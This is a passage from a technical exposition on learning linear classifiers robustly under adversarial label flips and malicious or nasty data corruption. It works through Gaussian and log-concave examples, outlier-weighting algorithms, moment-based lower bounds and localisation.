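| 0.30 | 0.27 | 46% | 47% |

The learner must also choose a maximum length for w. If the maximum is 1/0.03 instead of 1/0.12, clean examples stop influencing w once they are 0.03 from the learned hyperplane. The pancakes must then be half as wide, and an example three standard deviations from the centre has only half the data in its pancake. With the centres at 0.15, the guaranteed tolerance falls from 39% to about 21%.

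### The same example in a million dimensions

Now let d = 1,000,000. With inputs of length about 1, the standard deviation in each direction is 0.001. If the margin and the centres shrink with 1/√d as well, the centres are at ±0.015, the margin is 0.012 and τ is 0.006. Both pulls become ten times smaller:

(0.997 − η) · 0.0104 > 0.015η + 0.001 φ(z).

ρ and β depend only on the number of standard deviations, so they don't change either, and the threshold remains 39%. The margin of 0.012 is still twelve standard deviations, even though it is small compared with inputs of length 1. However, the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to d, so the learner needs about a hundred times more data.

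### What an offset costs

The example assumes that the boundary passes through the origin and that the learner is given this fact. If the learner must also fit an offset, the tolerated rate of flipped labels drops sharply.

Suppose the adversary flips half of the labels in the negative class, which is a quarter of all labels. The same data could have arisen if every example were truly positive and the adversary had flipped the other half of those examples. A classifier with an offset can label every input positive, so the learner cannot rule out this explanation. Any rule it chooses has a clean error of at least 25% in one of the two cases. Without an offset, a classifier that gets the positive class right labels the opposite class negative, so the second explanation is impossible.

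No method that learns an offset can therefore guarantee a small clean error at noise rates of 25% or more. The lemma's threshold is lower, at about 16% when the constant feature that represents the offset equals 0.15. With an offset, the two classes may be far apart in the learned direction even after folding, so a pancake is only sure to contain examples from one of them, and ρ falls to about 0.5. The constant feature also adds to the flipped examples' common pull if the adversary flips labels in only one class.

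### Why the clean error can be far below the noise rate

*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) considers an adversary who can change only labels and a learner that must handle any input distribution. At a noise rate of η, the lowest clean error the learner can guarantee is 2η if it outputs a fixed rule, and η if the rule may randomize its answers. At η = 10%, these limits are 20% and 10%, so they seem to rule out a clean error of 0.4% even at that noise rate, let alone at 39%.

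As in the Kearns and Li argument, the proof takes two rules that disagree on part of the inputs, here a share 2η, and lets the adversary flip half the labels there. For fixed rules, the proof places that whole region on a single input, so the learner must get all of it right or all of it wrong.

The argument requires two plausible classifiers that disagree on a small region. Such a pair may not exist when the components are log-concave and there is a margin. Each component lies wholly on one side of any hyperplane with a margin, so two classifiers that both have a margin must agree on all of a component or disagree on all of it. Li shows that if they agree on some components and disagree on others, the longest component mean must have norm at least √2·γ.

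In the two-class example, √2·γ is 0.17, while the centres are only 0.15 from the origin. Once the few examples inside the margin are set aside, any rival classifier through the origin with a margin of 0.12 must disagree with the correct one everywhere. The adversary would have to flip half of all labels to make the two indistinguishable. Adding the constant feature of 0.15 raises the norm of the centres to 0.21, which is large enough to allow a rival that disagrees on just one class. That rival limits the label noise that learners with an offset can tolerate to 25%.

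Even when only one rule is plausible, an efficient method may not find it. The lemma guarantees that minimizing the hinge loss will find it, without showing that the loss is small. At 39% noise, the correct classifier has an average hinge loss of about 0.8 at its best length, compared with 1 for w = 0, and it disagrees with 39% of the training labels. A practitioner who judged it by its training loss or error would think it had learned very little.

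### Comparison with the worst case

Without assumptions on the shape of the data, the noise rate that a convex minimiser can tolerate is only of order εγ. With γ = 0.12, the bound of Ben-David and colleagues implies that the error on the noisy labels is at most (1 + 1/0.12)η = 9.3η, and the clean error can be larger by η. This bound therefore guarantees a clean error of 0.4% only if the noise rate is below 0.04%. In the Gaussian example, the lemma guarantees the same clean error at a noise rate about a thousand times higher.

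In a million dimensions, with a margin of 0.012, the worst-case bound allows only about 0.005% of the labels to be flipped, while the Gaussian threshold is still 39%. The two differ because the worst-case constructions place a small share of the clean data close to the boundary and away from the rest, where it has little influence on the classifier. In the Gaussian case, almost every clean example has nearly all the others in its pancake.

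### The price of a smaller target error

The theorem requires a larger margin as β shrinks. In the extreme case Li considers, a target error of order e^(−√d) requires a margin that does not shrink as the dimension grows.

For Gaussian classes as far apart as those in the example, guaranteeing a clean error of two in a million with the same data moderately lowers the tolerated share of adversarial flips, from 39% to 31%. The calculation has to cover examples almost five standard deviations from the centre. The usable margin falls to 0.1025, since one example in a million is closer to the boundary than that. The pancakes must also be wider, with a best width of about 0.069, at which each pancake contains 97.7% of the data.

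Log-concave classes with heavier tails need much wider pancakes. Adhikari and Zeng use a width of 2σ(ln(k/ε) + 1) for k classes with standard deviation σ and target error ε. For two classes with σ = 0.01 and ε = 0.3%, this gives a width of 0.15, whereas 0.06 was enough for Gaussian data. If the width can be at most half the margin, the margin must be at least 0.30, and the centres must lie even farther out.

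Clean examples inside the margin count as corrupted, so their share α also limits how low an error the theorem can guarantee. In the Gaussian example, α is only 0.13%. If 5% of legitimate messages looked almost like spam, and legitimate mail made up half of the total, α would be at least 2.5%. The bound on the clean error would then be at least 2.5%, even if the adversary flipped no labels.

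## When the adversary can also change the inputs

An adversary who can only flip labels must use inputs from the clean distribution. Those inputs point in many directions, which keeps their combined pull on the classifier small. Under malicious and nasty noise, the adversary also chooses the corrupted inputs and can make them all pull the same way. In the spam example, a spammer could submit thousands of near-copies of one carefully written message.

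### How forged inputs overpower the plain hinge loss

If ηn forged examples have length 1 and all pull in the same direction, their linear sum norm is ηn. The condition in the dense pancakes lemma then becomes

(1 − η)ρ · √(γ² − τ²) > η.

The left side is less than γ, so the tolerated noise rate is of order γ, the rate Talwar proved for malicious noise. This is still higher than the rate of order εγ at which Long and Servedio's malicious-noise counterexample makes convex minimisers fail. Their counterexample relies on a rare clean point whose pancake can hold as little as a fraction 2ε of the data. Dense pancakes rule out such points except within the small isolated share.

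In the two-cluster example with 10,000 features, the left side is 0.104(1 − η), so the guarantee holds up to a noise rate of about 9%. With a million features, the margin is ten times smaller, so the guarantee holds only up to about 1%. Both figures assume that the learner discards inputs with length much greater than 1.

The support vector machine fails at slightly higher rates. Suppose every forged example has the input −w\* and the label +1, where w\* has length 1. At w = 0, the clean examples pull towards w\* with a total strength of 0.15(1 − η)n, and the forgeries pull the opposite way with a strength of ηn. Once η exceeds 0.15/1.15, or 13%, the hinge loss is lowest at −w\*, which misclassifies almost every clean example. No other forgeries of length 1 can make the classifier put the centre of the clean data on the wrong side at a lower rate, because all the clean examples would pull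 back with full strength if the centre were there. With a million features, the same attack succeeds when η is 1.5%.

A learner can detect this attack from the inputs alone. The average of (w\*·x)² is 0.023 on clean data, but 0.16 when 14% of the examples are forged this way. A learner who does not know w\* can look for the direction in which this average is largest.

### Soft outlier removal

Shen's algorithm uses this signal to weight the examples before it minimises the hinge loss. It has three steps.

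The learner first discards every input longer than r + ln(9n/δ), where r bounds the length of the cluster centres, n is the number of examples and δ is the allowed probability of failure. With a million examples and δ = 1%, the logarithm is about 21, so this step removes only inputs more than about 20 times as long as a typical one. The threshold is this high because log-concave data can include some long inputs, and the learner should keep all the clean examples.

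Next, the learner gives each remaining example a weight qᵢ between 0 and 1. The weights must satisfy two conditions:

- Σ qᵢ ≥ (1 − ξ)n, where ξ is an upper bound on the corrupted fraction
- (1/n) Σ qᵢ(v·xᵢ)² ≤ σ̄² for every unit vector v.

The first condition limits how much data the learner can remove, and the second caps the weighted variance, measured from the origin, in every direction. Shen sets σ̄² to 2(1/d + r²), twice the largest value the clean distribution can have, which leaves room for random variation in the sample.

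Suitable weights exist whenever the clean sample satisfies the cap, because the learner could give weight 1 to every clean example and 0 to every corrupted one. The learner cannot identify those weights, but any weights that meet both conditions are sufficient. If the adversary submits examples whose inputs look exactly like clean ones, those examples may keep full weight.

Each of the infinitely many directions has its own variance condition, and each condition is linear in the weights. For any proposed weights qᵢ, the learner can compute the direction with the largest weighted variance from the matrix Σ qᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ. If that variance exceeds the cap, the condition for that direction is violated, and the ellipsoid method uses it to improve the weights. This takes polynomial time.

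In the attack with 14% forgeries, suppose the learner sets ξ to 14% and the cap to 0.0226, the actual value for clean data. Removing a forgery lowers the average square along w\* about 44 times as much as removing a typical clean example. To get under the cap, the learner has to use nearly all of the allowed removal on forgeries, which reduces the forgeries' average weight to about 2%.

Finally, the learner minimises the weighted hinge loss

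Σ qᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ)) subject to ‖w‖ ≤ 1/γ.

This is still a convex problem. Shen suggests that a filter could replace the weights. The filter would repeatedly find the direction of largest variance and delete the most suspicious examples, so the last step would be an ordinary support vector machine.

### From a variance cap to a bounded pull

The variance cap limits how hard the corrupted examples can pull, even though the learner does not know which ones they are. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument that bounded the pull of flipped examples also works with weights. For any unit vector v and any numbers aᵢ between −1 and 1, it gives

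Σ aᵢqᵢ(v·xᵢ) ≤ √( Σ aᵢ²qᵢ ) · √( Σ qᵢ(v·xᵢ)² ),

with all sums over the corrupted examples. The first factor is at most √(ξn), because there are at most ξn of them. The sum in the second factor is no larger than the same sum over the whole sample, which the cap limits to σ̄²n. The weighted pull is therefore at most

√(ξn) · √(σ̄²n) = σ̄√ξ · n.

The length of the forged inputs does not appear in this bound. When r is of order 1/√d, so is σ̄, and as d grows the pull shrinks at the same rate as the margin.

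The weights may also reduce the clean pull. The total weight is at least (1 − ξ)n, of which corrupted examples account for at most ξn and clean examples outside a given pancake for at most (1 − ρ)n. At least (ρ − 2ξ)n is left for the clean examples inside the pancake. The rest of the proof follows the dense pancakes lemma, and the condition becomes

(ρ − 2ξ) · √(γ² − τ²) > σ̄√ξ.

For the two clusters with 10,000 features, the condition is (0.997 − 2ξ) · 0.104 > 0.150√ξ, which holds for ξ up to about 18%. With a million features, both sides are ten times smaller, so the threshold stays the same.

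| Noise rate in the two-cluster example | 10,000 features | 1,000,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Plain hinge loss: guarantee ends | 9% | 1% |
| Plain hinge loss: aligned forgeries reverse the classifier | 13% | 1.5% |
| Weighted hinge loss: guarantee ends | 18% | 18% |

The last row assumes a very large sample, a cap equal to the actual clean value, and a ξ equal to the noise rate. Its value is still well below the 39% for flipped labels, partly because the bound grows with √ξ. If the corrupted examples were independent draws from the clean distribution, their pull would be only of order σ̄ξn.

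### The proved constant

Shen's theorem covers mixtures of up to 64 equally common log-concave clusters. It was the first proof that an efficient algorithm can tolerate a constant rate of malicious noise (here 2⁻³²) in this setting.

The proof shows where most of this small number comes from. The learner supplies an upper bound η₀ on the noise rate and sets ξ = 2η₀. After some loosening, the condition on the pulls reduces to √η₀ ≤ ρ/64. With k clusters, the proof guarantees a density of ρ = 1/(4k), which is 1/256 for 64 clusters. The condition then allows η₀ up to (1/(64 · 256))² = 2⁻²⁸, so the published rate is 16 times stricter than the proof's inequalities require. Of this 2⁻²⁸, a factor of 2⁻¹² comes from squaring the share of a single cluster, 1/64, and the remaining 2⁻¹⁶ comes from loose estimates.

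For two clusters, the same inequalities allow a noise rate of 2⁻¹⁸, or about four in a million, whereas the direct calculation above gave 18%. The general proof counts only neighbours from the same cluster, but in the example almost all the data from both classes share one pancake.

Shen suggests that a value such as η₀ = 1/4 would work in practice. The guarantee does not cover this choice, because its condition uses the learner's bound η₀ rather than the true noise rate, and no pancake can be dense enough to satisfy it at η₀ = 1/4.

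The theorem's sample size is 2¹⁷ · d · ln⁴(8d/(εδ)), or about 5 × 10¹⁶ examples for a million features and ε = δ = 1%. Li found a gap in the proof, where the step that counts corrupted examples assumes that η₀ is at least 1/8. Requiring at least (3/η₀) ln(1/δ) examples closes the gap. At δ = 1%, this minimum is 59 billion, which the theorem's sample size already exceeds when ε is 1% and there are 20 or more features.

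### Classifiers that use few features

If the correct classifier uses only s of the d features, the learner can succeed with fewer examples. Zeng and Shen limit the length of the weight vector and the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and they cap the variance only in directions that satisfy both limits. Finding the direction of largest variance under these limits is NP-hard, so they impose the cap on a larger set that a semidefinite program can search efficiently. A cap that holds over the larger set also holds over the original directions.

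The number of examples is then of order s² ln⁵ d instead of d ln⁴ d, ignoring constants and the dependence on the target error. With a million features, of which 100 matter, the first formula is about seven times smaller than the second. Zeng and Shen prove that even without noise, some such problems need at least about s(ln(1/ε) + ln(d/s)) examples. They also cite evidence from related problems that efficient algorithms may need about s² examples.

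The proof covers malicious noise rates up to 2⁻²⁸. According to the paper, more careful constants would improve this to 2⁻⁹/k² for k clusters, or about 0.05% for two clusters. If the adversary can change only labels, the learner can use a simpler algorithm.

### Several classes and nasty noise

Nasty noise requires a separate argument because Shen's analysis treats the clean examples as independent draws from the distribution. A nasty adversary can delete the clean examples that help the learner most, so those that remain are no longer a random sample.

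Blanc and colleagues give a general conversion from malicious noise to nasty noise for algorithms that ignore contradictory examples, meaning that adding the same input twice with opposite labels doesn't change their output. If such an algorithm tolerates malicious noise at rate η, an efficient learner exists for nasty noise at nearly η/2. Hinge-loss minimisation doesn't ignore contradictory examples, because a contradictory pair at x adds a loss of 1 + |w·x| whenever |w·x| exceeds 1, which favours shorter weight vectors.

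Adhikari and Zeng clean the data differently. They group the inputs with a clustering method that tolerates corrupted points, then delete every example whose label differs from its group's majority label. Finally, they minimise the ordinary unweighted multiclass hinge loss on the remaining examples.

After this cleaning, a forged example survives only if it lies in one of the groups and has that group's majority label. The part of its pull that comes from the group's centre then helps the learner, and only its deviation from the centre can do harm. The harmful pull is at most of order σ√η · n, where σ² bounds each cluster's variance in any direction. Shen's cap must allow for the centres' distance from the origin, which is 15 times the clusters' standard deviation in the two-cluster example.

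The guarantee covers k classes whose clusters each contain roughly 1/k of the data. It tolerates nasty noise at rates up to 1/(2¹²k²), which is 0.006% for two classes and 0.0002% for ten. Adhikari and Zeng describe this as the first guarantee in this setting to tolerate a constant rate of nasty noise, even with two classes.

| Setting | Proved noise rate | Margin required | Examples, up to constants and logarithms |
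|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise, up to 64 log-concave clusters | 2⁻³² | 16 ln(2/ε)/√d | d |
| The same, with s relevant features | 2⁻²⁸ | 8(ln(1/ε) + 1)/√d | s² |
| Nasty noise, k classes, log-concave clusters | 1/(2¹²k²) | 8σ(ln(k/ε) + 1) | k²d |
| Nasty noise, k classes, bounded variance only | 1/(2¹²k²) | 8σ√(k/ε) | k²d |

The last two margins must also exceed a constant multiple of σ. For two classes with σ = 0.001 and a target error of 1%, the margins are 0.05 for log-concave clusters and 0.11 for clusters with bounded variance. At a target error of 0.01%, they are 0.09 and 1.13, and the second exceeds the length of a typical input. The clustering method also needs the cluster centres to be at least of order σ√k apart. With many classes, this can be a stronger requirement than the margin for log-concave clusters.

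The tolerated noise rate η falls as 1/k² because the bound on the corrupted pull grows as √η. Each cluster supplies about 1/k of the clean pull, so √η must stay below a constant multiple of 1/k. If the corrupted pull grew in proportion to η, the method could tolerate noise of order 1/k. Adhikari and Zeng leave open whether that is achievable.

Li extends the weighted hinge loss to nasty noise with a shorter argument. Deleting clean examples can only lower the sums in the variance condition, so suitable weights still exist. The deletions also remove at most ηn examples from any pancake, which lowers its density by at most η. The tolerated rate therefore falls only by a constant factor. Li cautions that this extension has been checked less than the paper's main theorems.

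### What second moments miss

The square root reflects a real attack, not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose the clean data have variance 1 in some direction, and the adversary places one example in 10,000 at a distance of 100 standard deviations. These forgeries add 0.0001 × 100² = 1 to the variance, bringing it to about 2, which a cap at twice the clean variance allows. Their pull is 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01 per training example, about a hundred times the pull of the same number of typical inputs. In general, a fraction η of forgeries at a distance of σ/√η adds σ² to the variance and has a pull of √η · σn.

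A filter with a removal budget could still delete these examples by chance. Li prevents this by placing genuine data in the same locations. The clean distribution has two small clusters on opposite sides of the centre, each at distance σ/√η, which together hold 2ηn clean examples. The adversary draws another ηn inputs from the same clusters, so a filter that uses only the inputs cannot distinguish them from the genuine ones. If the filter can remove at most 2ηn examples, then on average the adversary's remaining examples still have a total pull of at least √η · σn/3. The construction requires η to be at least of order 1/d, because otherwise the clusters would be too far from the centre.

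Higher moments can reveal distant forgeries. In the example with one forgery in 10,000, the forgeries add 0.0001 × 100⁴ = 10,000 to the average fourth power, which is 3 for a Gaussian. Li therefore replaces the variance cap with a cap on the weighted average of (v·xᵢ)^(2t), for a whole number t. Hölder's inequality takes the place of Cauchy–Schwarz and gives

Σ qᵢ|v·xᵢ| ≤ (Σ qᵢ)^(1 − 1/(2t)) · (Σ qᵢ(v·xᵢ)^(2t))^(1/(2t)) ≤ Ct · σ̄ · η^(1 − 1/(2t)) · n,

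where the sums run over the corrupted examples and C is a constant. Setting t = 1 recovers the bound with √η, and the exponent approaches 1 as t grows. The factor t comes from the heavy tails that log-concave distributions may have.

The learner must check the new cap in every direction, which is hard in general for fourth and higher powers. The algorithm instead requires that the cap minus the weighted average, as a polynomial in v, be a sum of squares. A semidefinite program can check this stricter condition, but its matrix grows very quickly with t. The table shows the bound on the pull for η = 0.01%, divided by Cσ̄n, and the number of rows in the matrix for 10,000 features.

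| t | Exponent of η | Bound on the pull | Rows in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.0100 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 0.0020 | 50 million |
| 3 | 5/6 | 0.0014 | 170 billion |
| 4 | 7/8 | 0.0013 | 420 trillion |

Most of the improvement comes from moving to t = 2, which is already impractical at this dimension. The best choice of t gives a bound of order η ln(1/η), the same order as when an adversary selects genuine log-concave examples. Higher moments also do not raise the tolerable noise rate above ρ/4, because the clean weight in a pancake must stay positive.

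Li's argument does not establish the claim that the fourth-moment filter also succeeds on the construction with small genuine clusters. Those clusters inflate the fourth moment of the clean data, so a cap loose enough for the clean data also allows the forgeries. The proof bounds the clean moments by a constant independent of the number of clusters, but the argument needs an extra factor of K^(t−1) for K equally common clusters. This factor changes the bound on the pull by only a moderate constant when there are a few clusters, but it brings the exponent back to 1/2 for every t when there are about 1/η.

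### The logarithm in the margin

Li's lower bound on the margin applies to learners that verify pancake density from moments. It holds because very different distributions can have the same low-order moments.

For example, a distribution with probability 2/3 at 0 and 1/6 at each of √3 and −√3 has the same first four moments as a standard Gaussian, but no mass between 2 and 4, where the Gaussian has 2.3%. These four moments alone are therefore not enough to show that a pancake covering this interval contains any data. In general, t + 1 points can match a distribution's first 2t moments, and for a Gaussian these points all lie within about 2√t standard deviations of the centre. To reach a target error of ε, the learner must handle examples about √(2 ln(1/ε)) standard deviations out, so it needs moments of order ln(1/ε).

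A larger margin avoids the problem because it allows wider pancakes, which reach the centre of the data. By Chebyshev's inequality, at least 8/9 of any distribution with finite variance lies within three standard deviations of its mean.

More computation would not preserve a constant noise rate, though Li presents it as the alternative to a larger margin. A narrow pancake far out in the tail contains little data, and the tolerated noise rate is at most a quarter of the pancake's density, so the rate would shrink along with the target error. The method cannot avoid the logarithm as long as it makes a single pass and needs pancakes of constant density.

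These barriers apply to particular methods and do not show that the learning problem itself is hard. The bound on second moments applies to filters that weight examples by their inputs alone. The bound on the margin does not cover Shen's algorithm, which never checks the density of a pancake. Li leaves open whether repeating the filtering on a shrinking band around the current hyperplane could avoid the logarithm.

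### A floor on the clean error

By contrast, Li's lower bound of η/(2(1 − η)) on the expected clean error under malicious noise holds for every algorithm on some mixtures, no matter how much computing time the algorithm has.

The construction for η = 5% uses 19 equally common clusters, each uniform on a ball of radius 0.05. Eighteen are centred at the same point, with first two coordinates (0.15, 0.15), and the last is centred at (0.15, −0.15). One candidate classifier uses the sign of the first coordinate, so it labels everything positive. The other uses the sign of the second coordinate, so it labels only the last cluster negative. Both have a margin of 0.1.

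Clean examples from the last cluster make up 0.95/19 = 5% of the data the learner receives. The adversary uses its 5% to submit inputs from the same cluster with the opposite label. The learner then sees as many positive as negative labels there, whichever candidate is correct. If it picks one of the candidates, it risks misclassifying the whole cluster, which is 5.3% of the clean data. A hyperplane that cuts the cluster in half has an error of 2.6% in both cases.

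This does not contradict the guarantees of a much smaller clean error, because the last cluster lacks dense pancakes. A pancake around one of its examples in the direction of the second coordinate holds only 5.3% of the clean data when τ is at most half the margin. By the lemma's count, the clean examples in this pancake pull with a strength of at least 0.004n, while the forgeries can pull with 0.011n. The lemma applies only if we count the whole cluster as isolated, which makes its bound on the clean error at least 5.3%.

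This attack does not work at low noise rates when the data is a mixture of a few large clusters. Two candidates with a margin must disagree on whole clusters, and the adversary can hide the disagreement only if those clusters make up at most η/(1 − η) of the data. With K equally common clusters, the attack requires a noise rate of at least 1/(K + 1), which is 9% for ten clusters and 33% for two.

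## Log-concave data without a margin

Talwar's theorem allows a clean error far below the noise rate because there is a gap between the classes. A single log-concave distribution centred on the correct hyperplane has no such gap, so a slightly tilted hyperplane becomes a plausible alternative. For Gaussian inputs, two hyperplanes through the centre at an angle of 3.6 degrees disagree on 3.6/180 = 2% of the points. An adversary who flips the labels of half of these points, or 1% of all labels, makes the two hyperplanes indistinguishable. Any classifier the learner picks then has a clean error of at least 1% for one of the two possible correct hyperplanes.

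The goal therefore changes to an error within a constant factor of OPT. Measuring error on clean or noisy labels changes only the constant, since a noisy error of C·OPT implies a clean error of at most (C + 1)·OPT. Methods differ mainly in whether they reach this goal or only a larger error, such as √OPT, which is 10% when OPT is 1%. Unless stated otherwise, distances below assume inputs scaled to variance 1 in every direction.

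### Flips far from the boundary

In *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise*, Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues (2020) proved that minimising a single convex loss cannot achieve an error of order OPT, even on Gaussian inputs. One pattern of flipped labels works against every non-constant convex loss that never increases with z. The adversary chooses which labels to flip using only two coordinates, one along w\* and one perpendicular to it. It leaves the labels near the centre of this plane unchanged and relabels the distant points according to a hyperplane nearly at right angles to the correct one, which flips about half of the distant labels.

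To see the effect, take all the points at distance r from the centre of the plane. Turning the weight vector slightly changes their total loss exactly as if the labels had turned the other way. That would change labels only where they switch from positive to negative. Changing the label of a point with |w·x| = s changes its loss by up to

D(s) = φ(−s) − φ(s).

Near the centre, the labels switch on the correct hyperplane. A weight vector of length ρ, tilted by a small angle θ, has |w·x| = ρr sin θ there, so D is small and the force that would undo the tilt is weak. Among the distant points, the labels switch at points that lie almost along w, where |w·x| is close to ρr and D is large. For the hinge loss, D(s) is 2s up to s = 1 and 1 + s beyond that. For every convex loss, D(b) is at least (a + b)/(2a) times D(a) when a < b. The few distant points therefore outweigh the many near ones until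 θ is roughly the share of distant points multiplied by their distance.

For standard Gaussian data in the plane, the farthest 2% of points lie more than 2.80 from the origin, and the farthest two in a million lie more than 5.12 from it. This distance grows like √ln(1/OPT), so the error is at least of order OPT·√ln(1/OPT). For log-concave data with exponential tails, the error is at least of order OPT·ln(1/OPT). If the probability that a point lies farther than t from the origin falls only like 1/t^s, the lower bound is of order OPT^(1 − 1/s), which is 4.6% for s = 3 and OPT = 1%, ignoring constants.

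The logarithmic factors grow very slowly. The table gives the clean error of the hinge minimiser, with unlimited data and no limit on the length of w, when the relabelling hyperplane is perpendicular to the correct one.

| Share of labels flipped | Clean error on Gaussian data | Clean error with exponential tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 × OPT | 1.3 × OPT |
| 0.0001% | 1.3 × OPT | 2.7 × OPT |

At a noise rate of 1%, this attack causes at most 1% clean error for the hinge loss on Gaussian data, and an adversary can force that much error on any learner. The theorem rules out an error bound that is a fixed multiple of OPT at every noise rate, but it does not show that convex losses do badly at ordinary noise rates.

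Even averaging, the simplest convex method, which uses the mean of yx as its weight vector, matches the Gaussian lower bound up to a constant. Balcan and Haghtalab describe a result by Kalai and colleagues that its error on Gaussian inputs is at most OPT plus a term of order OPT·√ln(1/OPT). In the example with 1% of labels flipped, the weight vector tilts by 3 degrees and the clean error is 1.7%.

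### Bounded noise on a uniform disc

Convex losses can also fail without distant points. In *Efficient Learning of Linear Separators under Bounded Noise*, Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues (2015) considered inputs spread uniformly over a disc, with each label flipped at random with probability at most η. The correct classifier is still the most accurate one on the noisy labels, so a good method should approach it as the data grow. They proved that hinge-loss minimisation does not always do so, however small η is and however the loss is scaled.

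The construction picks a second classifier at a small angle to the correct one. It adds label noise only to the points between the two hyperplanes and to those closer to the second hyperplane than to the correct one. The hinge loss on a mislabelled point grows with its distance from the hyperplane, so the noise adds less to the second classifier's loss than to the correct classifier's.

As the angle shrinks, the noisy region approaches two opposite quadrants of the disc. Suppose each label in those quadrants has a 10% chance of being flipped and all other labels are clean, so that OPT is 5%. Solving the optimality conditions for unlimited data gives a hinge minimiser tilted by about 4 degrees, with a clean error of about 2.3%. At a flip probability of 1%, the clean error is still 0.17%. Averaging does worse at a flip probability of 10%, with a tilt of 6.3 degrees and a clean error of 3.5%.

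Random classification noise flips labels at the same rate everywhere, so on this disc it would be symmetric about w\* and would not tilt either method. Under bounded noise, the adversary chooses where flips are likely, and an uneven pattern is enough to tilt the minimiser.

### Logistic regression and the square root of OPT

The upper bound for logistic regression comes from Frei and colleagues' comparison of total losses. The bound includes a term of order OPT/γ from the flipped labels and a term equal to the fraction of examples within γ of the correct hyperplane. Without a margin this fraction is not zero, but for isotropic log-concave data it is at most 2γ, a bound they call a soft margin. Choosing γ of order √OPT balances the two terms, so gradient descent on the logistic loss has an error of at most order √OPT, up to logarithmic factors.

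If the data are Gaussian and the correct classifier has a weight vector of length 1/γ, the clean examples contribute at most 0.4γ to its average hinge loss. If the adversary flips the labels of the 1% of examples farthest from the hyperplane, those examples contribute 0.01 + 0.029/γ. The sum is smallest at γ = 0.27, where it is about 0.22, so the comparison guarantees a noisy error of at most 22%. With 0.01% of labels flipped, the guarantee is 2.6%, so reducing the noise by a factor of 100 reduces the bound by a factor of less than 10.

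The bound improves if fewer points lie near the boundary. When the share of points within γ of the boundary is of order γ^p, the same balance gives an error of order OPT^(p/(1+p)). For p = 2 and OPT = 1%, this is 4.6%, ignoring constants. As p grows, the bound approaches OPT.

Ji, Ahn and colleagues (2022), in *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss*, showed that the square root is unavoidable for logistic regression under the usual assumptions. Their data lie in a plane, almost entirely within the unit disc, and the correct classifier is the sign of the first coordinate. For OPT = 1%, the distribution has four parts:

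- 1% of the data, all mislabelled, lies in two small squares at distance 1 from the centre, on the diagonal that runs from upper left to lower right.
- 20% lies in two strips along the correct boundary, each 0.1 wide and 1 long. One is just right of the boundary in the upper half of the plane, and the other is just left of it in the lower half.
- About 7% lies around (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which makes the variances equal.
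- The remaining 72% is uniform over the disc.

All labels outside the two small squares are correct. The mislabelled points keep the weight vector short, at about 14, because a longer one would make their loss too high. At this length, even the outer edge of a strip has z of only about 1.4 under the correct classifier, so the strip examples still pull noticeably. After multiplication by their labels, these examples all pull upwards, and no equal group pulls down. Most of the tilt therefore comes from correctly labelled examples. The mislabelled points matter mainly because they keep the weight vector from reaching a length at which those examples would stop pulling.

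The theorem's lower bound on the error is √OPT/(60π), which is only 0.05% when OPT is 1% and exceeds OPT only when OPT is below about 0.003%. The actual minimiser's error is larger than this bound. For this distribution, solving the optimality conditions at OPT = 1% gives a tilt of about 8 degrees and a clean error of about 3%. At OPT = 0.01%, the clean error is about 0.3%, nearly 30 times OPT.

### Repairing the tilt

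In this example, the density jumps at the edge of each strip. Ji and colleagues rule out such jumps with a condition they call radial Lipschitzness. This condition requires that, in any plane through the origin, the density at a fixed distance from the origin changes only gradually with the angle. For a Gaussian, the density at a fixed distance is the same at every angle.

Let W be the length of the minimiser, θ its angle to w\*, and K a number that measures how quickly the density can change with the angle. For bounded inputs, their proof leads to

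c₁Wθ² ≤ c₂Wθ·OPT + c₃Kθ/W.

The left side is the loss that the tilt adds by misclassifying points. The first term on the right bounds how much the tilt can reduce the loss on false labels, and the second bounds the reduction from uneven density. Dividing by Wθ gives c₁θ ≤ c₂·OPT + c₃K/W². The minimiser's length W is at least of order 1/√OPT, so θ is at most of order OPT, and so is the error. Without the condition, the last term in the original inequality is only known to be at most a constant divided by W. The angle can then be as large as order 1/W, which allows an error of order √OPT. Data with exponential tails add logarithmic factors to both results.

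If the density does jump, minimizing a second convex loss corrects the tilt. The learner first runs logistic regression and scales the result to a unit vector v, whose angle to w\* is at most of order √OPT. Starting from v, it then runs stochastic gradient descent on the loss max(0, −z). This version of the hinge loss is zero for every correctly classified example, however close to the boundary, so examples like those in the strips contribute nothing to the gradient once they are on the correct side.

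This loss is useless on its own because w = 0 minimises it, so the learner considers only vectors with w·v ≥ 1. This constraint works only if v is reasonably good, since otherwise it could favour the wrong direction. An angle of order √OPT is small enough, because the resulting mismatch adds only about OPT² to the loss. The second step reaches an error of order OPT + ε for bounded data and OPT·ln(1/OPT) + ε for data with exponential tails. With exponential tails, the number of examples it needs grows with d/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

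### Localisation

Awasthi, Balcan and Long had already reached order OPT for all isotropic log-concave distributions in *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise* (2013). Their method, localisation, minimises the hinge loss several times, each time using only examples near the current hyperplane. Balcan and Haghtalab present it as a short loop. The learner starts with a unit vector w₁ less than 90 degrees from w\*. In round k it knows that the angle between wₖ and w\* is at most αₖ, and it does the following:

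1. Keep only the examples with |wₖ·x| ≤ γₖ, where the half-width γₖ of this band is a fixed multiple of αₖ.
2. Minimise the average of max(0, 1 − z/τₖ) on these examples, where τₖ is a fixed fraction of γₖ, over vectors of length at most 1 within an angle αₖ of wₖ.
3. Scale the result to length 1, call it wₖ₊₁ and halve the angle.

A constant error rate inside the band is enough to halve the angle. The two hyperplanes disagree on a fraction of the data proportional to αₖ, and because the distribution is log-concave, only a small part of that disagreement lies outside the band. The band holds a fraction of the data proportional to γₖ, so an error rate of a few percent inside it adds only a few percent of γₖ to the overall error. After about log₂(1/ε) rounds, the angle is of order ε.

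The hinge loss works inside the band because false labels there have little influence on the loss. In the full data set, a flipped example far from the hyperplane can add many times more loss than one near it. Inside the band, w·x is typically of order γₖ for every candidate w, since the candidates are all close to wₖ. The loss is scaled to the same width, so a flipped example typically adds only a constant. The impossibility result for convex losses does not apply because it concerns minimising one convex function over all the data, whereas localisation solves a sequence of convex problems and uses each result to choose the examples for the next.

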